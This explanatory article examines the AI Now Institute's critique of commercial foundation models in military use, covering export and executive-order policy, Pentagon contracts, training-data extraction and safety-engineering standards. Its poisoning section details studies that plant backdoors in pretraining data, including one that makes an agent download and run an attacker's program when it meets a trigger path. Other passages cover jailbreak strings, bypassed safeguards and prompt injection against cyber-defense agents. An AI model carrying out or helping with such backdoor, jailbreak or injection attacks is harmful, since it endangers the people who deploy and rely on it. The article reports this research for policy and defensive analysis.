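# The AI Now Institute's critique of commercial foundation models in military use

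## Who made this critique, and what was it responding to?

In October 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American policy research organization, published *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper on the military use of AI models that companies built for the general market. *Mind the Gap* argues that these models give adversaries new ways into military systems, and that the personal data inside them can be used for surveillance and targeting. It concludes that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial models. The short summary on the institute's page for the paper says more firmly that separate military systems "will be necessary".

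### The authors

Heidy Khlaaf, the lead author, is the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a safety engineer. Her doctorate is in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. According to the institute, she has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear power plants. Such audits contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

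Khlaaf also worked at OpenAI, as a senior systems safety engineer from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, the introduction to a podcast interview with her. She led the safety evaluation of Codex, a tool that writes computer code, which OpenAI was then developing. She later directed engineering for the AI assurance team at the security firm Trail of Bits, where she led cyber evaluations for the launch of the British government's AI Safety Institute.

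Her background shows in the paper's method, which the authors call "claim-oriented". An assessor takes a specific claim about a system, worded so that evidence could prove it false, and checks the system against it. The authors say this is ordinary practice in defense and other safety-critical fields, and that people promoting military AI have neglected it. In September 2026, Khlaaf applied the same standard to predictions of human extinction from AI, telling CNN Business that they also have to be falsifiable. The AI Now Institute lists those remarks among its press coverage.

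Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, had written about the AI industry's economics before this paper, including "Open (For Business)", a 2023 study of concentrated power and "open" AI with Whittaker and David Gray Widder. *Mind the Gap* cites that study for the point that the public can access the commercial models on which military versions are built, whether or not the company publishes the model itself. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, which covered the paper on the day of its release, quotes West on the government's speeding up of FedRAMP, its security approval process for cloud services, to get generative AI into agencies faster. West took this as a sign that officials would make exceptions for the technology, and concluded that voluntary ethics principles were not enough.

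Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Half of the paper deals with personal data, a subject close to Signal's own concerns. "Data is the fundamental issue here," Whittaker told Defense One, arguing that broader American privacy law would leave adversaries with less personal data to exploit.

The AI Now Institute doesn't specialize in military matters. Its press coverage from November 2026 includes AI in nursing and US-China policy. In July it published "Double Agents", about the cyber risks of AI agents meant for defense.

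### Foundation models, ISTAR and CBRN

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on very large data sets, that people can adapt to many tasks. For example, the model behind ChatGPT can draft a letter, translate it, and fix a spreadsheet formula. A foundation model built for the general market is a commercial model, even after the company adapts it for a military customer. A military-exclusive model would not be built on a commercial one. Khlaaf told Defense One that the companies then pitching to the military were offering models already trained on commercial data, and weren't talking about models trained purely on military data.

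ISTAR stands for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which means finding, watching and selecting what a military may strike. The paper's example is the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft that can fly for many hours, follow a vehicle and attack it.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People in AI policy fear that a model could help someone without the expertise to make such a weapon, for instance by coaching them through producing a nerve agent.

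The authors argue that concern about AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons had drawn attention away from its use in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). They regard the CBRN danger as hypothetical, whereas militaries were already using AI to find targets. Their main evidence came from Gaza, where the Israeli military had used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. Lavender reportedly marked people as suspected militants. The authors state twice that none of the three is a foundation model, though Defense One's report described Lavender and Where's Daddy as if they were. They cite the systems as a precedent for what error-prone predictions from personal data can do.

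### The policy debate of 2023 and 2024

The critique appeared during a debate in Washington over whether to regulate the largest AI models. Some warned that rules would hold back innovation, while others wanted the strictest possible measures against future catastrophes. Khlaaf and her co-authors thought this debate had largely overlooked the military uses already under way. The policy they criticized most was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

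The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, the security around them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

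Until the Commerce Department settled on technical criteria, the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. The reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster with exactly that capacity would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

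Khlaaf and colleagues objected that almost no model in 2024 had crossed the threshold, so the reporting rules did not cover the military's use of foundation models at the time. They also argued that computing power is not a reliable measure of ability. Developers could build equally capable copies of large models with much less computing power, they wrote, and a small model made for one military job may do it better than a large general one.

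On CBRN, the order is somewhat broader than the paper's account of the debate. Its definition gives three examples of serious risk: first, helping non-experts obtain CBRN weapons, then automated cyberattacks and models that evade human control. Surveillance and targeting are not among them.

The other argument concerned model weights, the numbers set during training that determine a model's outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The order required companies to report who possessed the weights of their dual-use models and how they protected those weights, and policymakers were debating whether to limit the public release of weights. Khlaaf and colleagues called the security case for such limits unsubstantiated. They argued that attackers can already work out some of a model's training data and parameters by sending it large numbers of queries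 and studying the answers, so keeping the weights secret protects less than it seems to.

Both objections come from a view about what governments should control. The US restricted exports of high-performance computers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s and of strong encryption until the 1990s. The authors say that AI's chips and software developed from familiar technology, and that existing export rules already cover many of them. They consider the data a model learns from to be the part peculiar to AI. A second Biden order, of February 2024, restricted transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to "countries of concern" but did not cover models trained on such data, and the authors wanted that gap closed.

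President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda that he canceled that day. Executive Order 14110 had been the basis for the reporting duty at 10²⁶ operations. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, instead identifies "covered frontier models" by their ability to carry out cyber operations, which agencies measure in classified tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. Under the text of that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

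### What the Pentagon has bought

When the paper came out, the military had bought little generative AI. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to evaluate the technology and recommend uses for it. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) still described most of the military's generative AI work as small projects and tests.

In December 2024 the Pentagon replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. Clark reports in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots* that the cell's program would cover 15 uses for generative AI, from command and control to software development, and would start with pilots on four of them, two in warfighting and two in administration. The Pentagon also set aside $40 million for small companies working on generative AI.

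On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded much larger contracts, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO (2025) called this a "commercial-first approach". The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering a single question. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had not said which missions the work would support.

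More detail emerged only after a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. In them, the companies agree to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making, and to forecast the risks of their own products. These prototypes became the basis for tools on classified networks. A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world.

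On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection. The War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) now includes Oracle as an eighth in its official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Anthropic was missing because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use its models.

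The agreements allow "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, and Level 7 handles more tightly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The Miami Herald reported, citing a Pentagon official, that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreed to terms, with formal contracts to come. The department did not disclose what it was paying each company.

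Adoption has been fastest in ordinary office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it at the end of August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the eligible workforce as 3 million. According to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026), the military version of ChatGPT handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

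By September 22, 2026, 1.7 million people had used the GenAI.mil portal, and about half a million of them were using generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) attributes these figures to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense. He said the department had roughly 80,000 generative AI users in early 2025, when staff relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that higher figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The portal can't have had more users in one week than all its users to date, so the two officials probably used different dates or counting methods. By either figure, more than half the workforce has tried it.

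How much people can do with the portal varies. The department says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents through it. But Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that one official said agents could not be built there, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems.

The military also uses commercial models on its classified systems, including Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that combines battlefield data for commanders. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. Mazol said the newest commercial models would go onto the department's secret and top-secret networks and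 into its special access programs, which restrict information even more tightly.

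## Why does "Mind the Gap" say commercial models endanger military systems?

The argument in *Mind the Gap* has five steps:

1. Policy built around CBRN weapons, computing thresholds and the release of model weights misses ISTAR, where militaries already use AI.
2. What sets an AI system apart is its data. Companies train commercial models on personal data, which also serves surveillance and targeting, including by adversaries.
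3. No method reliably removes that data from a model or keeps attackers from extracting it.
4. Nobody can trace all the data and labor behind a commercial model. It may therefore carry poisoned data or hidden faults that military tuning does not remove.
5. It "may be necessary" to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial models.

The worries about personal data and poisoning are largely independent, since a company could remove every name and address from its training data and still ship a poisoned model. Research since 2024 has strengthened the case about poisoning much more than the one about personal data.

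### Targeting and the CBRN debate

Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that militaries were already using AI for ISTAR, but they had little evidence that any of these systems were foundation models. Their American examples come mostly from sales material. Microsoft had suggested that images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. The contractor Primer Technologies advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from open-source intelligence (public material such as news and social media posts). The systems that had already contributed to civilian deaths, including Lavender, were Israeli and were not foundation models.

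Stronger evidence came in March 2026, when NBC News reported that the US military was using AI to help plan air attacks on Iran. The AI Now Institute lists the story among its press coverage. The distinction between Lavender and a foundation model may also matter less in practice. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf describes targeting as a chain of several kinds of algorithm, in which the flaws of each carry over to the next.

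The CBRN danger is harder to call hypothetical now than it was in 2024, when "Mind the Gap" cited a RAND exercise in which teams planning a biological attack did no better with a language model than with the internet alone. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. The danger is still hypothetical in that both companies were judging what a model might enable, not reporting an actual weapon. The paper's argument about ISTAR depends only on policymakers having neglected targeting, not on the CBRN risk being small, and the 2023 executive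 order did leave targeting out of its examples of serious risk.

The claim in "Mind the Gap" that almost no model passes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations went out of date within months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that xAI used several times that much computing to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the reporting rule the month before. The paper's other objection, that computing power is a poor proxy for ability, has held up better. The June 2026 order relies on tests of ability instead, but those tests don't cover targeting.

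Khlaaf and colleagues also wrote that companies were tuning commercial models on military data because deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". The quoted claim is wrong as stated, or at least very misleading. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad on newly written problems, and AI has since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. In a 2026 statement, Khlaaf says more cautiously that models are "unlikely to be able to solve" such tasks, and applies this to the novel situations that arise in war. Success in mathematics doesn't settle whether models can handle those situations, because a proof can be checked line by line, whereas an analyst looking at an unfamiliar kind of decoy may not learn the right answer until after the strike.

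### Whether protecting the weights is futile

"Mind the Gap" calls the debate over releasing weights futile because attackers can reconstruct parts of a model from its answers. In one study it cites, "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", Nicholas Carlini and others sent queries to two older OpenAI models and recovered only the final layer of each, which is far from a working copy.

Distillation is a more serious threat. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which requires access only to the teacher's outputs. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, says the technique is a major reason the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one public leaderboard shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Yet Elbaum wants the Pentagon to have exclusive access to breakthrough models before the public does, which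 makes sense only if a head start is worth having. Training a student takes time and money and produces only an approximation of the teacher. A thief who copies the weights has the real model the same day and can remove its safeguards. Protecting weights therefore still helps, though less than a policymaker who has never heard of distillation might assume.

### What an adversary gains from personal data in a model

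Khlaaf and colleagues say AI links commercial data collection to "automated weapons' target lists" through its use of personal data. Companies scrape this data from the web or buy it from data brokers. An adversary could also buy it from brokers, so it is unclear what risk the model adds.

A language model adds very little as a store of facts about people. It may have memorized someone's email address from a web page, but it has no running record of where that person goes. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, published in July 2026, describes data the US military has reportedly bought. US Special Operations Command paid for location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and several branches bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

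The larger gain is in analysis. Older tools linked two data sets by finding an identifier that appeared in both, such as a phone number. Language models can link them using what a person wrote and how they wrote it. According to Just Security, researchers have used them to match pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and to identify some interview participants whose identifying details had been redacted. Models can also infer political views from text that never states them, and no one has to sort the material into categories first.

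In these cases the user supplies the personal data and the model interprets it. *Mind the Gap* gives another example, in which someone connected a face-recognition service to Meta's smart glasses, and a foundation model inferred a stranger's name and job from the web addresses the service returned. Whittaker similarly told Defense One that Ukraine can't build anything like Lavender because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. Removing personal data from training sets would probably leave most of this analytic ability intact, since a model can learn to read and draw inferences from ordinary text. Limiting the sale of personal data would address the problem more directly.

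### Extracting and removing the data

Models memorize some personal data, and attackers can extract some of it. In a 2023 study that "Mind the Gap" cites, Milad Nasr and others got ChatGPT to output thousands of passages of its training data, some with people's contact details. Researchers have since disagreed about how large the problem is.

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They gave each model the 200 tokens, or word pieces, that came before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle on an English web page, and checked whether the model reproduced that detail exactly. They then translated the prompts into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The attack still recovered some of the data, although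 a search for a sample of the translations found none online.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think that most reported leaks are guesses. A model that sees a person's name and employer can often work out the email address without having memorized it. They measured how much each prompt overlapped with its target by dividing the length of the longest string the two share by the target's length. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the emails it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. Many of the phone numbers it got right came just after a nearly identical number, such as a fax line. When the team counted only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to almost nothing in all 32 languages.

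Guessing probably doesn't explain everything that Nazare and colleagues found. Their recovery rate dropped sharply when they paraphrased the English prompts, which suggests that the models had memorized particular passages. But this dependence on exact wording also limits the threat, because an attacker who already has the 200 tokens before a phone number can probably find the page it came from. Neither study tested models the size of those the Pentagon buys.

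"Mind the Gap" is mostly right about how hard it is to remove data. It cites research showing that "unlearning", which tries to erase a record's influence on a trained model, can expose that record to reconstruction. The cited study's subtitle is "Simple Models are Vulnerable", so it is weak evidence about foundation models. Nazare and colleagues review better evidence: a fact that developers delete in English typically survives in Spanish or Chinese, and scrubbing personal data before training works poorly on very large collections. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, does offer a mathematical guarantee, but it takes a lot of computation and makes the model worse. The claim in "Mind the Gap" that "no effective approaches exist" goes slightly too far, though no one has a method that works at full scale without heavy computation or a worse model.

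A military's own data may be more sensitive. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning made models more confident in predicting personal details from the tuning data. How often a detail appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in whether it leaked, so removing duplicates would not reliably prevent leaks. In larger models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, tuning did not consistently increase the number of details that attackers could extract.

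### Traceability and data poisoning

Militaries require traceability, a documented record of every component, data source and contributor that went into a system, so that they can tell whether someone has tampered with a weapon or its software. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models can't meet this requirement because companies train them on huge scrapes of the web and rely on many workers to label data and score answers. Any of those workers could give malicious feedback, and outsiders could poison the data by planting material that makes the model misbehave later.

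In 2024 the best evidence on web poisoning came from researchers who showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy up web addresses that a data set pointed to. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at something more ordinary, the comment sections under web pages. They simulated the attack on archived pages and estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set:

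- 3.4% of pages had comments.
- 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the pages that were left passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13% of web pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training set.

An attacker may not need to poison many pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. In this case, the behavior was writing gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues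 estimated, an attacker would have to comment on a little under 200,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is more of a nuisance than a weapon. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The military needs to know whether a dangerous backdoor survives the tuning that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in October 2026, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to tune each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which stood in for names that occur naturally on a target's machines.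 When the agent encountered such a path, the backdoor was meant to make it download and run the attacker's program.

The largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The paths in the test were not in the poisoned documents, so the models had generalized from those documents. Clean tuning barely changed the result. For the largest model, the rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a buyer who tested only for performance would not detect the poisoning.

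Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Their comments promoted one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and tuning removed more of that bias from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. The two results may be compatible, because tuning could remove a mild preference but not a rule about a situation that never comes up in the tuning data. If so, military tuning would be a poor defense against the backdoors a military should fear most, though none of these studies used military data.

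Hu and colleagues also used far more poison, about 100 million tokens for their main result, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. At Hu and colleagues' lowest dose, roughly 500,000 tokens, some attacks on the largest model still succeeded. The models in all these experiments were small by commercial standards, and the researchers planted the poison themselves. The researchers showed that an attack is feasible, but not that anyone has poisoned a model the Pentagon uses.

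Traceability would help less than "Mind the Gap" suggests. The paper says it should "guarantee" that no part of the development process is compromised, but a complete record would list a poisoned comment as text from an ordinary web page, because that is where it came from. Once someone discovered the attack, the record would help investigators find which models had trained on that page. It would help more with human risks, because it could at least narrow the list of people who handled the data.

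### Attacks on finished models

Khlaaf and colleagues also say that "it is always possible" to construct attacks that transfer "across all existing foundation models". They cite a 2023 study by Andy Zou and others, who found strings of characters that made models answer harmful requests. The strings worked in most attempts on GPT-3.5 but in only about 2% of attempts on Claude 2. An experiment on a few models can't show that such attacks are always possible or that they transfer to all models. Later testing does support the more modest claim that safeguards can be bypassed. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though on some models this now took its experts hours instead of minutes.

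In July 2026 the AI Now Institute published "Friendly Fire", which showed that attackers could turn popular AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against users who had deployed them for cyber defense. It concluded that such agents are "not fit for purpose in safety-critical and national security domains", because the underlying models cannot separate untrusted data from instructions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had replied to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. Roey Eliyahu, who heads the firm Salt Security, agreed in the article that the weakness is structural. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI said the weakness shouldn't rule out AI for defensive security work.

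The demonstration supports a warning about agents that read untrusted material and can also run commands. The much broader conclusion, a ban on all national security work, would depend on how far a military can restrict what an agent reads and does. Such restrictions are hard to impose in intelligence work, because much of it involves reading material that an adversary may have written.

### Separation and the five recommendations

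The case for insulating military AI from commercial models rests mainly on poisoning and traceability. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-exclusive model would still make errors and that attackers could still extract data from it. They also cite Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who warned in 2023 that commercial models come with built-in security weaknesses and advised against using them in operations. Whether a military-exclusive model would perform better overall is a question they leave open, and one of their recommendations is to find out. The five are:

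1. Treat personal information in training data as a national security risk.
2. Require traceability for every military AI system, along with established methods of secure development.
3. Assess whether developers can build military-exclusive models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect sensitive intelligence.
4. Restrict the flow of citizens' personal data that adversaries could use for targeting, and extend the restrictions to models trained on it.
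5. Protect human rights when governments use these models, for example by limiting the collection and transfer of personal data for intelligence purposes.

The last recommendation addresses a gap in American law. Agencies buy data from brokers that would require a warrant to get from a phone company, and a government could train its own models on that data. Just Security reports that the House passed a bill in 2024 to stop many such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The replacement requires agencies' use of AI to respect privacy law and civil liberties, but does not explain how agencies should ensure this.

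## Do the companies' safety claims meet military standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a follow-up to "Mind the Gap", Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering for something much weaker. A company may show that its model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but a commander can't infer from that whether the model can distinguish a rocket launcher from a water truck.

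### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and West take their framework from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. In Starr's framework, society sets a risk threshold by deciding how much risk it will tolerate from a technology, and engineers measure the risk and show whether a system meets the threshold. Someone must act on a risk above the threshold, but people may accept one below it. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

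The threshold also depends on how people weigh different kinds of harm. Starr compared disabling one person for a year with disabling 365 people for a day each. The total is the same, but many people would consider the first worse. He thought that militaries and autocracies give too much weight to harm to society as a whole, while democracies also consider what happens to each individual. He saw technical experts making the decision, instead of advising on it, as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and West argue that, by this standard, an AI company that chooses both the dangers to test for and the pass mark has taken over a decision that belongs to society.

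Acceptable risk has historically been set less democratically than the AI Now Institute suggests. In a 1969 article in *Science*, Starr estimated it from accident statistics, reasoning that people's past behavior reveals what they will accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, when American nuclear plants had been running for almost three decades. The Pentagon doesn't hold a public debate about each weapon either. Under its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, and an official formally accepts whatever risk remains, with greater risks requiring a more senior official.

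The military standard separates the people who build a system from those who accept its risk, and the Pentagon could apply that rule to commercial AI right away. Khlaaf and West go much further, calling for new bodies of civil society groups, legislators and judges to agree on thresholds for AI. They admit this could take decades, and they don't propose a numerical threshold for any military use.

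### "Safety revisionism"

Safety engineers consider a system safe if the risk of harm from using it in a particular setting is tolerable. AI companies often use "safety" to mean alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) or limits on dangerous abilities. Khlaaf and West call this change of meaning "safety revisionism". Even a model that pursues its developers' goals perfectly can make errors, such as misreading a photograph.

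Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about safety cases. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets an existing threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead described "a robustness target set based on a safety case", so the target was based on the same argument meant to show that the system met it. Khlaaf and West also object to company claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". No one could test such a claim without a definition of catastrophe or a stated probability.

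The term "red-teaming" has changed meaning too. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. In AI, the term usually means probing a model for harmful outputs, which the developer then trains it to avoid. Military test and evaluation, by contrast, is meant to establish that a system meets its specification and works safely where people will use it.

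Khlaaf and West compare this with type certification in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration approves each aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and has no test for a generic vehicle that might fly, float or drive. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles is poor evidence that it can help select targets. The Israeli military has used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza. Research that Khlaaf and West cite found such models less accurate in Arabic than in English, so a high score on an English test would have been little help in deciding whether to use them for this work.

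The FAA certifies aircraft engines separately. An aircraft maker can rely on that approval but must still show that the whole aircraft is safe with the engine installed. General tests of a foundation model could play a similar part in approving a military system, as long as nobody treats them as approval of the system itself.

Researchers who write safety cases for AI mostly accept the traditional definition. Joshua Clymer and others, whose 2024 paper Khlaaf and West criticize, ask developers to first describe the system, its deployment setting and the outcomes they consider unacceptable. A developer can then argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy. For very advanced systems, the developer can also rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute likewise defined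 a safety case as an argument about a particular training or deployment context.

The companies have a good reason to adapt the method. Traditional hazard analysis usually starts with a known function and examines how it could fail. A general-purpose model has no single function, and some of the worst harm could occur when it does exactly what a user asks. Established safety engineers have also taken up the problem. In 2025, John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York proposed a safety case that covers both the model's general abilities and the system around it. Khlaaf and West consider this an improvement but say that it, too, lacks concrete thresholds.

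The accusation of revisionism is therefore too broad. An argument that a model won't help terrorists can be a legitimate safety case for that risk, but using it as evidence that a military tool works is misleading.

### Safety Integrity Levels and the Lavender figures

Khlaaf and West use Safety Integrity Levels (SILs) as an example of numerical thresholds. Engineers use SILs to rate safety functions, which are parts of a system meant to prevent accidents, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The level depends on how often the valve fails to open when it should. A valve that fails once in 1,000 emergencies reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000.

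| Level | Works when needed | Fails when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | More than 99.99% | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 99% to 99.9% | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 1 | 90% to 99% | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases. The error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were only tools for analysts.

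If the reported figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people (10% of 37,000). With an error rate in the level 4 range, it would have wrongly marked at most about four.

This comparison is only illustrative, because the levels measure failures of a safety function and Lavender wasn't one. The closest thing to a safety function was the person who checked each name before a strike. With 3,700 wrong names on the list, a level 1 check would miss between 37 and 370, while a level 4 check would probably miss none. Designers of chemical plants commonly assume that a trained operator mishandles an alarm about one time in ten, which is at the bottom of level 1. An officer with the same error rate would approve about 370 of the wrong names.

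### Comparing AI with people

No human analyst is likely to meet level 4 either. In August 2021, American personnel tracked an aid worker's car through Kabul for about eight hours, mistook the driver for a bomber, and killed ten civilians. A military that rejected every tool with an error rate above 0.01% might keep using a worse human process.

Khlaaf and West nevertheless reject human performance as a threshold. They say that the classic work on risk concerned systems such as reactors, for which human labor was never an alternative. That argument is weak for targeting, which people have always done. Their better argument is that AI fails differently from people and less predictably. Analysts who make different mistakes can catch each other's, whereas a model may misread the same kind of truck in every image.

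They also cite research on self-driving cars, including a 2016 RAND report in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock were warning about how much evidence the comparison needs, not arguing against making it. A year later, Kalra and David Groves estimated that allowing self-driving cars once they were slightly safer than the average driver would save more lives than waiting until they were almost perfect.

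The evidence is harder to collect in war, because a military may never learn whether the person it killed was a militant. Error rates can also mislead if AI increases the number of strikes. A tool with half the human error rate that produces ten times as many targets will produce five times as many wrong ones. Human performance is a sensible minimum standard for a targeting tool, but a military would also need a limit on total harm.

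### Testing before the July 2025 contracts

Khlaaf and West say that Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's first generative AI task force, evaluated models' general capabilities when it should have used established military methods. They add that its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, promised "rapid user-centric experimentation" but gave few details about testing. In early 2024, however, the Pentagon hired the company Scale AI to develop tests for language models using questions and answers from military staff. This partly met the objection about context, but Scale was not a disinterested tester because it also sold AI products to the military.

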